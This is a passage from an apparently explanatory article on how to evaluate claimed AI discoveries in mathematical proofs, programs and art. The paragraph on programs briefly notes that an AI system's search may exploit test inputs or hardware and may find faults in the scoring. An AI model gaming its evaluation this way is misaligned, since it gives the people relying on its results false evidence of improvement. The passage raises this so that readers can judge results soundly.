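For a mathematical proof, the third question is mostly about whether a proof checker accepted it and whether the formal statement is the one people care about. Failed attempts don't weaken a valid proof, so the fifth question is only about how much effort it took. Who confirms the proof matters much less, since anyone can run the checker. The second question is as hard as in biology, because an old theorem can contain the answer in different terms.

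A program needs a test on inputs and hardware that the AI system could not exploit during its search. The number of candidates matters because a large search will find faults in the scoring as well as real improvements. For the first question, a programmer should ask whether the speed or accuracy comes from a new algorithm, a known technique in a new place, or a weak standard of comparison. A complaint like Mestre's is also possible, because companies keep much of their best code private.

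With a picture or a poem, the third question becomes what the work resembles, and the answer depends on which earlier works you compare it with. The number of discarded versions means something different here, because choosing one image from 500 is part of the artist's contribution. It is also worth asking whether the people who praise or dismiss the work knew that an AI helped make it.
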